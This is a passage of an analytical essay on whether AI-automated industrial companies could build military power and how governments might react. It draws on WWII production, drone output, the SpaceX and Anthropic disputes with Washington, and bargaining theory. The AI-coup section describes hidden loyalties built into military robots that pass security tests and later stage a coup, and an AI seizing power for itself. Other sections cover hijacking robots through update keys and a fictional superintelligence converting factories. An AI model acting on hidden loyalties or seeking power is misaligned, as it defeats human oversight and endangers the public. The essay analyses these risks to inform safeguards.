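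Ford lost much of the time to tooling. The Ann Arbor District Library records that the bomber needed more than 30,000 metal stamping dies, as many as eight or nine new car models would need. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24, so workers had to keep altering expensive tools. Ford's engineers also had to learn to work with aluminium. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) explains that car workers could enlarge a hole in a steel fender to make it fit, but that this was unacceptable in an aluminium aircraft part. Workers also kept leaving. In the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943), Ford's president, Edsel Ford, said that more than 10,000 had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces.

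Robots would ease most of these problems. They could adapt to design changes more cheaply and hold tight tolerances from the first day, and they would not be drafted. Willow Run itself needed fewer workers as it improved. Employment fell from a peak of 42,506 in June 1943, when the plant was still missing its schedules, to 28,411 a year later. An AI company with flexible factories might therefore do in months what took Ford three years, although no one has yet run such a factory.

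William Knudsen, the General Motors president whom Roosevelt brought in to organise arms production, had expected the delays. He thought it would take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to the USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. Willow Run took almost exactly that long. Time magazine reported that Knudsen wanted carmakers to use their mass-production skills in new factories built for the job, rather than build aircraft on their existing lines. "Conversion" can therefore be a misleading word, because for complicated weapons the carmakers' managers and engineers were often more useful than the machines they already had.

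The country also lost time before most firms started to convert. Donald Nelson, who chaired the War Production Board, told the 1942 conference that America had "wasted the golden months" before it entered the war, partly because managers feared being left with too much capacity afterwards. Gropman dates the first mobilisation agency to August 1939 and the last supervisory one to May 1943, and argues that better organisation could have produced more weapons sooner. A single company could avoid some of this delay, because its managers could order its own plants to convert. But it could not ration steel or stop other firms' production, as Nelson could.

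American production in the Second World War is in one respect weak evidence about a private arsenal, because the government ordered the weapons, paid for many of the plants, and trained and commanded the crews. The military controlled the thousands of bombers that Ford built.

### Drones

A small attack drone is mostly a hobby drone with an explosive charge added, whereas a B-24 bomber had little in common with a family car. Both kinds of drone have electric motors, propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small computer to keep them level.

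This is one reason Ukraine has been able to produce so many drones. In July, Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, reported President Volodymyr Zelensky's figure of 10 million a year and a target of 20 million if foreign partners help. Large drones are much scarcer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) estimated that Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or roughly 110,000 a year. If both figures are right, only about one Ukrainian drone in a hundred is long-range.

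Russia has concentrated on large drones. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) reported in October that Russia makes 10,000 drones a month, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. That fits the agency's estimate that Russia's drone order for 2026 is more than 100,000, cited in Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026). The newest models have jet engines. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000 a Month?*, Russia took about two and a half years to go from experiments to that rate. This is somewhat faster than Willow Run, though the drones are much simpler aircraft.

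These numbers are rough and come from one side in a war, which wants foreign help and has reasons to stress both its own capacity and the enemy's. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives only 2,000 jet drones a month. The Rosatom documents that Vivdych describes are also hard to reconcile with the intelligence estimate of 10,000 a month. If 28,000 extra drone bodies a year would be a 78% increase, Russia was making about 36,000 a year, less than a third of the 120,000 in that estimate. The figures may cover different models or years. Still, by even the low estimates, a country under heavy sanctions is making tens of thousands of long-range weapons a year.

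China publishes no comparable figure for military drones, but its civilian industry may matter more. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, and Ukraine and Russia have relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. Since 2023 Beijing has restricted exports of several drone components. China therefore has a lot of latent military power in factories that mostly serve photographers and farmers. An AI company that made millions of small robots would have many of the same suppliers and skills.

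The bottleneck then moves to explosives. If each of Ukraine's 10 million drones carried a kilogram, they would use 10,000 tonnes a year.

### Measuring latent power

Political scientists have tried to put numbers on national strength for decades. The best-known attempt is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on the causes of war. It averages a state's share of six world totals:

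index = (population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) / 6

The index's steel and energy components measure industrial capacity, including capacity that has not been converted to military use. The index suits states much better than companies. A company that made all the world's steel and used all its energy would get only a third of the maximum score, because it would have no population or army. The index can also overstate a company's military power. China Baowu, a state-owned steelmaker, produces about 7% of the world's steel, which alone would give it a score of about 0.012, similar to that of a mid-sized European country, although no one considers it a military threat.

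In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argues that the gross size of an economy is a misleading measure of power, even for states. A populous country can have a huge economy but need most of it to feed, govern and police its own people. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but lost both Opium Wars. Beckley proposes measuring what is left after these costs, and uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough proxy.

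Beckley measures power by the resources left after subtracting costs such as feeding a population and providing security. An automated company would look strong by this measure because it would have no population to feed. But his proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, doesn't work for such a company. With 10,000 employees and $480 billion of output, it would produce $48 million per head, and multiplying its output by that figure would give an absurd result. The company also avoids most security costs because its home state protects it, but it would lose that saving if the state became the threat.

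Input-output tables may be a better guide than either index. Binder, who uses them to estimate growth, writes that American military planners adopted them after the Second World War to study how fast industry could rearm. Tables for a company's own plants and suppliers would show gaps that a single score would hide, such as having plenty of motors but no source of propellant.

### An illustrative sum

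A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. American manufacturing adds about $0.48 of value a year for each dollar of physical capital. At that rate, a company with $1 trillion of plant, the starting point in Davidson's scenario, would add about $480 billion a year. If it put a fifth of this into weapons, it would be spending $96 billion worth of industrial effort on them. The Pentagon requested about $205 billion for procurement in fiscal 2026, so the company's effort would be nearly half of what the US military spends on buying equipment. (President Trump has called for much larger defence budgets from 2027, which would lower the share.)

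A company could become militarily important long before it owned half of the world's machines, or even 1% of them. With $100 billion of plant, the same fifth would come to $9.6 billion a year. At $500 each, a common rough price for a small attack drone, that would buy about 19 million drones a year, close to Ukraine's target for the whole country. $100 billion is less than twice the reported cost of Terafab, Musk's planned chip complex.

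The sum leaves out a good deal:

- The plant may be the wrong kind. A chip factory can't press armour plate, and a data centre can't make anything solid.
- Conversion takes time, during which the company earns less and attracts attention.
- The $0.48 ratio comes from factories full of human workers. A company without them would first need robots that could do their jobs.
- Value added excludes the cost of bought-in materials. The finished weapons would be worth more than $96 billion, but the company would depend on suppliers who could refuse to sell.
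- A yearly budget is not an arsenal. The United States has decades of accumulated ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons, along with more than a million trained people in uniform.

Some of these gaps would narrow as automation advanced. Binder argues that an automated economy needs no arms workers and ever fewer soldiers, which would solve the labour problem if the robots were good enough. He adds that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, but the advantage grows that large only if the leader keeps reinvesting. If a company's output would double in a year with full reinvestment, diverting a fifth of that output to weapons would stretch the doubling time to about 15 months.

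A company that wanted military strength later would therefore have a reason to build very few weapons now. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a similar choice. In 2028, a superintelligent AI directs the conversion of ordinary factories, explicitly following the model of the Second World War. Some of the new capacity goes to weapons, but most goes to building more capacity, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. Although the scenario is not evidence, the incentive it describes is real. A government looking for stockpiles of missiles could miss the period when the company's military potential was growing fastest.

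Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure is presumably based on a rich economy doubling in about 30 years at a little over 2% annual growth. But a company that grew by copying existing robots and factories would have more of the same technology, without 30 years of new inventions. Its AI would have to produce those inventions, which is possible but a separate assumption.

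### Military power without a weapons factory

Some civilian products are militarily useful without modification. A space company's satellites can photograph troop movements, and they can carry military communications, as SpaceX's Starlink network has for Ukraine. An orbital rocket shares engines, guidance and staging with a long-range missile, which is why the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement among 35 countries, covers both. To use its rockets as missiles, the company would still need a warhead that could survive re-entry, and other countries' satellites would detect every launch.

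Cyber operations need even less industry. Binder reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities, days after the model's release. Anthropic had no factories to convert to military production. Hacking can disable power grids and communications, but it can't hold territory, and defenders can repair systems and change passwords. Hacking would be most valuable to a company that also had physical force or wanted to delay a government's response.

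Robots could provide both. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, warns that millions of civilian robots, including driverless cars, drones and humanoids, might be one software update away from serving an enemy. In one of its examples, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services. The ports handle about a third of US container shipping.

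Vermeer and colleagues worry mainly about outsiders breaking into the robots, and they explicitly set aside countries that build robots for war. But a manufacturer wouldn't need to break in, because it would already hold the keys that authorize its software updates. Better cybersecurity, which is much of what they propose, would keep out hackers but wouldn't stop the manufacturer from using that access.

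Some other proposals from Vermeer and colleagues would also limit a manufacturer. Robots could accept updates only while plugged into authorised charging stations, which would make it harder to change millions of machines suddenly. Regulators could forbid general AI in robot controllers, or give authorised officials a way to shut robots down remotely. They could also ban fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, which would keep human workers in explosives plants. Vermeer and colleagues admit that most such limits have an economic cost, because they restrict dangerous abilities that also make robots useful.

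For now, civilian robots seem to pose more danger of sabotage than of conquest. Humanoid robots are still scarce and limited. Cars are far more numerous, but they can't climb stairs or guard prisoners. A robot army would have to keep working without its usual chargers, mobile networks and repair shops, all of which a government could try to cut off.

### Laws against private arsenals

American law makes it difficult to convert a factory to weapons production openly without the government's consent. Any US company that manufactures defence articles, such as missiles or military drones, must register with the State Department, even if it never exports them. Federal law bars private buyers from owning machine guns made after May 1986, and requires makers of bombs, grenades and similar weapons to have licences and register what they make. It also bans anti-aircraft missiles unless a government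 authorises them. Since 2018, flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached has required permission from the aviation regulator.

Every state also restricts private military units in some way, and in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886) the Supreme Court upheld a state law against armed groups drilling and parading without a licence. Federal law makes it a crime to launch a private military expedition from American soil against a country at peace with the United States. Companies may hire armed guards, but they can't lawfully organize them into a military unit.

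Weapons registration and licensing laws matter most before a company is militarily strong. Registration gives officials an early record of who makes weapons, and ordering explosives or running a live-fire test without a licence would give them grounds to act. Suppliers and employees who feared prosecution might refuse to help. A fine would be much less likely to deter a company that had already built a large armed force in secret.

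The laws have little effect on latent power, because they mostly cover weapons and armed groups, not the ability to create them. A company needs no arms licence to own a million general-purpose robots, a carbon-fibre plant or a large stock of batteries, and nobody has to register a weapon design that an AI could produce in an afternoon but hasn't yet. The laws also don't stop a company from making arms for the government. A Pentagon drone contract would let it work lawfully on designs, explosives and live tests. The main thing it would still lack is control of the finished weapons.

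## What the home government would fear

A company that sold robots to the army could still control them if it had secretly decided whom they would obey. This possibility would alarm a home government most, but it has the least evidence behind it. Governments have much more experience with companies that threaten to stop a service or supply it only on their own terms.

### A rival force

People who stage a coup usually need a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow their orders or at least stay in barracks, and afterwards police, civil servants and engineers have to keep the country running. Any of these people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, so that a handful of people, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. Davidson discusses the argument at length in a podcast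 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

The main worry is that leaders will replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. An army might adopt robots one unit at a time because they cost less and keep soldiers out of danger. Ministries might replace their staff in the same way. If these systems obeyed the person at the top rather than the law, eventually no one would be left in these jobs to refuse an illegal order.

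Heads of state and generals could do this most easily, since they already command the forces that AI would replace. A chief executive would have to build a force or corrupt someone else's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that the people who run an AI project could corrupt one by building hidden loyalties into the systems they sell, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gather power until they could act openly.

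Automated factories would help with all of this, because they could produce the robots with few human employees around to notice anything odd. The company might not need many robots of its own if it had supplied most of the army's. Partly for this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and they want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties.

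No one has attempted such a coup. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. An AI with other aims could keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful executive, but it would hardly reassure a government.

The argument also applies to the government. A president who took over the company to prevent a coup would acquire the robots and could decide whom they obey. Legislators and judges might therefore fear the takeover as much as the company.

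### Withdrawal of services

A company can seriously harm a government just by switching off a service the government relies on. The United States learned how exposed it was in June 2025, when President Trump fell out with Elon Musk.

Musk had endorsed Trump in 2024 and then led the administration's cost-cutting programme, DOGE. He announced his departure on 28 May 2025. Three days later the White House said it was withdrawing the nomination of his associate Jared Isaacman to lead NASA, and Musk began to attack Trump's budget bill in public. Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs* (2025) reports that on 5 June Trump suggested on social media that he could end the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would "begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately", but took this back about five hours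 later. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, reducing its market value by $152 billion.

The Dragon capsule carries NASA's astronauts to and from the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner, the other American option, had serious technical problems, so losing Dragon would have left NASA dependent on Russia, as the Associated Press reported in *Musk's threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (2025). NASA's plan to bring the station down safely in 2031 also relied on Dragon. SpaceX was also launching most of the Pentagon's satellites and had a contract to build a large network of spy satellites.

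Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, called on the president to seize and nationalise SpaceX. Others wanted Trump to take control of it under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president require firms to accept and prioritise defence orders. On 7 June Warren (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote to the acting national security adviser, Marco Rubio, to ask what would replace SpaceX's services and whether anyone had analysed the government's powers under the DPA. She also mentioned a milder option, a federal law that lets the government use a company's patents without a licence. But patents alone would not have enabled the government to launch astronauts into orbit, because SpaceX would still have had the rockets, the factories and the people who knew how to use them.

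Officials looked for alternatives to SpaceX. NASA and the Pentagon urged three rival firms, Rocket Lab, Stoke Space and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster, according to a Washington Post report relayed by KMJ, a Californian radio station. On 9 June the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in a "scorecard" for each SpaceX contract, listing its value and any competitors who could do the work. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) gives these details, citing the Wall Street Journal, and reports that officials found most of the contracts too critical to cut. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) adds that officials considered the contracts essential to both the Pentagon and NASA.

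The government still had no replacement for SpaceX 17 months later. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) reported that one was probably years away, and that SpaceX had won at least $10 billion in new federal contracts since Musk left the government. SpaceX carried out nearly 94% of American orbital launches in 2025 (85% according to Politico) and about 90% in 2026 up to November. The Pentagon had just offered Rocket Lab a conditional loan of $150 million, which is small next to SpaceX's new contracts.

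In October 2026 SpaceX turned down military launches for business reasons, not because of a quarrel. *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026) relays Politico's report that the Space Force tried to book launches for three future missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered. SpaceX planned to retire its Falcon 9 rocket in favour of the much larger Starship, which it expects to be more profitable but which many military satellites aren't designed to fit. One competitor's rocket had been grounded earlier in the year, and another had exploded on its only Florida launchpad. A senior Space Force official played the problem down. Still, a government may find such a refusal harder to reverse than one caused by a quarrel it could settle, because the company may have no reason to change its mind.

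SpaceX has also used its position to bargain over price. During the American war with Iran in 2026, the Pentagon was using Starlink terminals to guide attack drones. SpaceX argued that the Pentagon was paying about $5,000 per terminal for connections worth closer to $25,000 (Jeans, 2026, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*).

The Starlink dispute in Ukraine went further, because it affected the fighting. Ukraine's drone operations had come to depend on a military-grade version of Starlink, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). In October 2026 the connections slowed, disrupting operations that Ukraine relies on for its defence (Associated Press, *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine*, 2026). For about ten days Musk blamed Washington, saying that the US government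 decides such limits. Full speed returned on 24 October, and Musk changed his explanation, saying that SpaceX had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes. "We simply enforced our terms," he wrote (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026).

If the first explanation is right, Washington has more control over Starlink than critics fear, but only through a company that may publicly contradict it. If the second is right, a private executive weakened one side in a war and let his own government take the blame. Either way, foreign governments could not tell for ten days who had made the decision.

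A company has limited power to pressure the government by threatening to withdraw its services. Musk dropped his threat to retire Dragon after five hours, and experts quoted in *Trump-Musk showdown threatens US space plans* (Ahmed and Causit, 2025) stressed that the government and SpaceX depended on each other. But the government depends more on SpaceX than SpaceX does on it. *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that US agencies provided one-fifth of the company's 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion. SpaceX could lose that revenue and remain a large business, while the government would lose most of its access to space without SpaceX. A company whose factories mainly supplied its own expansion would need government customers even less.

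### Terms for the armed forces

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a contract that both sides had accepted. Dean Ball, whom EconTalk (2026) introduced as the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, describes the contract's history in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. The Biden administration negotiated the use of Anthropic's Claude models for classified work, and the Trump administration reviewed and expanded the deal in July 2025. When the dispute reached a crisis in late February 2026, Claude was still the only frontier model known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

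The contract ruled out use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which find, track and kill targets without human involvement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could automatically combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, and do so on a huge scale. He thought some of this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He accepted that they might one day be vital to national defence, but said that today's AI was too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to help make it more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

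In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful purposes", as Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* recounts. Suspicion had also grown over the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The military gets Anthropic's models partly through the contractor Palantir. According to a Semafor report that Stratechery quotes, a Palantir executive took a question from Anthropic about the raid as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected.

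Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Amodei and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to allow unrestricted use. Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* reports that Anthropic stood to lose its $200 million contract if he refused. Hegseth also threatened to force compliance through the Defense Production Act, or to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in government work. Amodei refused. According to Lawfare, Trump banned Claude from government systems that Friday and Hegseth announced the designation, which Anthropic later fought in court. Within hours, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

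The two threats conflict less than Amodei suggests. He called them contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. But when the armed forces rely on a supplier they don't trust, that reliance makes the supplier both essential and dangerous.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, used the dispute to make a broader argument, starting from the view that international law is effective only where somebody has the force to back it. The United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea, he argues, because North Korea has nuclear weapons, so some capabilities can limit even the United States. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, Anthropic is building "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military", and no state would let a private company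 keep one and dictate how it may be used. In his view, Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

Thompson admits that current models are nowhere near this powerful, and he says he doesn't want the government to destroy Anthropic. His claim is about what states do when something threatens their freedom of action, so it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, made the more conventional argument that elected leaders should control the military, and that even a reasonable-sounding restriction would leave executives to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive".

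Ball agrees that the Pentagon had a point. Military contracts are full of restrictions, such as which countries a communications system may operate in or the conditions in which a fighter jet is certified to fly. But these are mostly technical, whereas Anthropic's limits looked more like policy, and Ball thinks companies probably shouldn't set policy for the armed forces. He says officials gave two reasons for changing their minds: they worried that Anthropic might withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation, and that its terms might apply to the military indirectly, through other contractors who had built Claude into their products.

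Ball objects to the remedy. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and told its other contractors not to accept such terms from their suppliers. By trying to cripple Anthropic's whole business, it signaled that a company is not free to refuse the government's terms and simply walk away. Ball sees this as an attack on private property and expects it to make investment in American AI riskier and more expensive.

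Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accuses Thompson of treating a prediction as approval. Wiblin argues that a powerful government isn't right to crush a company just because it probably will. This is a fair criticism of some of Thompson's phrasing, but it doesn't refute the prediction.

Wiblin also objects that the government's actions don't fit this motive. He argues that a government that had just concluded that AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would worry about all of them. It would think about leaks to China, propose laws and try to keep AI researchers on its side. The Trump administration did none of this. It punished one company, Anthropic, and signed a deal with OpenAI on looser terms that would do nothing to stop OpenAI from gathering military power. According to Wiblin, the government even accepted the same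 conditions for ending the contract from OpenAI that it had found intolerable in Anthropic's. He adds that Anthropic's contract did not allow it to cut the military off suddenly, which undercuts one of the worries Ball describes.

Wiblin is probably right about the motive, so the dispute is poor evidence that Washington already fears a private power base. Thompson also presents a false choice, because Ball's milder remedies were available and would have solved the Pentagon's actual problem. But Thompson is still right that if a company gained enough military power to limit what its own government could do, that government would have a strong reason to subordinate it, whoever was in office. Wiblin more or less agrees with this in the abstract.

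The conditional also fits an industrial company better than it fits Anthropic. If the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract, it would no longer depend on Claude once it had a substitute. But a company that owned a million robots and the factories to make more would still have them after losing its contract. Ball's remedies work against a supplier that the government can stop using, and would do little about a company whose strength didn't come from government business.

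### Theft and sabotage

Even a loyal company could be dangerous if a foreign state infiltrated it. A rival that copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have the AI without paying to train it. The designs for robots and machine tools are almost as easy to copy. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China.

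Factories are much harder to steal, but concentrating them in one company makes sabotage more rewarding. Vermeer and colleagues' RAND paper on hijacked civilian robots shows the worst case. If a single manufacturer held the update keys for most of a country's robots, a foreign intelligence service could hijack them all by breaking into that one company.

A foreign state might also use the company's products or influence its leaders without stealing anything. Warren reminded Rubio that she had raised reports of Russian forces using Starlink terminals in 2024. Two other senators had asked for a review of Musk's role in defence contracts after reports that he was regularly in contact with senior Russian officials, including President Putin. Neither request established wrongdoing, but a government would take such reports more seriously if they concerned the owner of much of the country's industry.

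These are good reasons for security rules, vetting and help from counter-intelligence, but weaker reasons for a takeover, because governments also lose secrets. Soviet spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances.

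### A conflict the government didn't choose

Companies with their own power have pulled their home countries into wars before. In 1784, after the East India Company had fought a series of expensive wars in India, the British Parliament barred the company's governors from starting another without approval from home, except in response to an attack. Orders took months to arrive by sea, and later governors kept conquering territory.

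Starlink has put SpaceX in a similar position, though with a more cautious owner. In 2023 Musk revealed that he had refused a request to activate the network around Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Musk made this decision himself, though the US government might well have made the same one.

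A company could also provoke a conflict just by growing. Thompson makes a version of this argument about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. As long as China needs those chips, it has a reason to leave Taiwan alone. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and predicts that AI will be as important as nuclear weapons. Thompson thinks that if both happened, China's best move might be to destroy TSMC so that nobody had advanced AI. A rival country that expected one American company to outproduce it within a few years might reason the same way about that company's factories.

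Thompson's example is about export policy, which Washington sets and Amodei can only lobby for. Invading or blockading Taiwan would also harm China far more than losing the chips would. Nationalization could stop an executive from starting a conflict, but rapid growth would still provoke rivals, who might find the factories even more alarming if the Pentagon controlled them.

### Taxes and workers

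Ordinary companies depend on their employees, which gives the employees some power over them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Workers can also strike, resign or talk to the press. An automated company would have few employees who could do any of this, so the public would lose one of its ways of finding out what the company was doing.

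Governments rely on people for tax revenue. In fiscal 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes raised more than 80% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax raised about a tenth. If robots took over most work, much of the tax on wages would disappear, and the government would have to collect more from whoever owned the robots. A government that relied on one company for a large share of its revenue would find it hard to confront that company, much as some countries are reluctant to confront their largest oil producer.

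The government could also become less accountable. Rulers who need their citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army have to give them something in return. Some political scientists argue that oil wealth has weakened this bargain in countries where the state can fund itself from oil, although others dispute how strong the effect is. A government that got its income from an automated company, and robot soldiers from that company's factories, would need its citizens even less.

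This concern differs from the others because some people in power might welcome the outcome. Voters and legislators have reason to fear a state that no longer needs the public, but a president may not, and might prefer sharing in the company's independence to ending it. The change would be slower than a coup or the shutdown of a satellite network, and legislatures could respond by taxing capital, land or electricity. In 2026 the problem is still distant, since even Tesla, with its plans for millions of robots, employs more than 100,000 people.

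### The company as a national asset

Most governments with a large and successful industrial company try to stay on good terms with it. Texas is giving SpaceX a grant towards Terafab. In 2022 South Korea's president pardoned Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, who had been convicted of bribery, and the government said the country needed his help with the economy. Taiwan treats TSMC as part of its protection against China.

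On this view, a loyal industrial AI company would make its home country safer. It could build drones and ships faster than any rival and would keep the best robots out of foreign hands. SpaceX already gives the United States a large advantage in space, despite complaints about relying on it. The president of a trade association for space companies told Novelly that Starlink and its military version were "one-of-a-kind capabilities". Even Thompson, who thinks the state will have to subordinate Anthropic, wants the company to be an American champion.

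Industrial power might not automatically lead to intervention, because the home government could see the same factories as an asset or a threat, depending on whether officials expected to control them in a crisis. A government that was confident of controlling them would have good reason to help the company grow. It might offer land, cheap loans and defence contracts, all of which would make the company harder to control if the government turned out to be wrong.

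Loyalty can also be personal, and then it may not survive an election. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts. By November 2026 Trump had vowed to "protect" Musk, while the Democrats who had just won control of Congress were promising to investigate how SpaceX had won its contracts and why Starlink had slowed down in Ukraine. Novelly reports that Musk responded by offering to cancel any contract the government didn't want.

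## Why a government might act early, late or not at all

An offer like Musk's is easy to make and to withdraw. When a company expects to be much stronger in five years, officials have to ask what would make it keep any promise it makes today, even a sincere one, once it has that strength.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal fails because a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the deal later. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used it to explain why states fight even though war is destructive and there is nearly always a settlement both sides would prefer. A side that will soon be stronger can promise to keep its demands modest, but both sides know that nothing will hold it to the promise once it has the strength. The other side may therefore do better by fighting while it is still ahead.

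In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is the Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had dominated the oil trade, it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. A government could fear an industrial AI company for the same reason. Without ever using violence, the company might one day refuse a tax or a court order and dare officials to respond. Two sides can end up fighting even if they understand each other perfectly and neither has bad motives, because the change in strength creates the temptation to break the deal.

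Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in coups and civil wars, where the rule of law is weak. What matters is that the shift in power is large and fast. In his simplest case, with patient parties, bargaining breaks down if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If a takeover would destroy a fifth of a company's value, the government's chance of prevailing would have to fall by more than 25 percentage points before bargaining failed. If a takeover would destroy half the value, no fall would be large enough.

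Powell also discusses a later result of Fearon's about states bargaining over territory that brings military strength. As long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the declining state keeps conceding and never fights, because each small concession is better than a war. A government could lose control of a company in this way, by granting it land, then a power plant, then a licence to make explosives, without a fight ever seeming worthwhile.

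### A state and a firm under its law

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to countries and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one of them develops superhuman AI. In Fearon's theory, states can't make binding agreements because no higher authority can enforce them. A company and its home government, unlike two countries, have courts, so if the company signs a contract and breaks it, a judge can fine it or freeze its accounts.

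An ordinary company can solve the commitment problem by making promises that courts will enforce. But judges rely on the police, and the police rely on the army as a last resort. A company's legal promises are only as credible as the state's ability to enforce them, which would shrink as the company gained industrial power. The commitment problem therefore arises within a country only when officials think the company might become able to defy them.

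The state also starts from a much stronger position against a company than it would against another country. It can arrest executives and cut off the company's electricity without bombing anything. It can replace the company's directors or break the company up, and many employees would probably obey a court over their employer.

On the other hand, the government might not keep its own promises. One of Powell's examples of a commitment problem is that one Congress can't bind the next. If a president promised to leave the factories in private hands in return for inspections, a successor could still seize them, using the inspectors' reports as a guide. A company that expected this would have reason to hurry, hide its progress or build abroad, and any of these would give the government more reason to act early.

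### A two-period version

A simple calculation with two periods, now and later, shows how these considerations combine. It is a deliberate simplification that treats the state as a single decision-maker who knows all the numbers:

- *V* is the value to the state of having the final say over the company's capacity.
- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the state's chances of prevailing if it acts now or later.
- *c* is the cost of acting, which is the same in both periods.
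- *b* is what the state gains by leaving the company alone in the meantime, such as taxes and cheap equipment.

Acting now is worth *p*₁*V* − *c* to the state. Waiting and acting later is worth *b* + *p*₂*V* − *c*. The cost cancels out, so the state acts now if

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*V* > *b*.

The later confrontation need not happen. The company could offer the state a settlement worth *p*₂*V* − *c*, and the state would accept because it could get no more by fighting. Fearon describes this kind of unwelcome peace.

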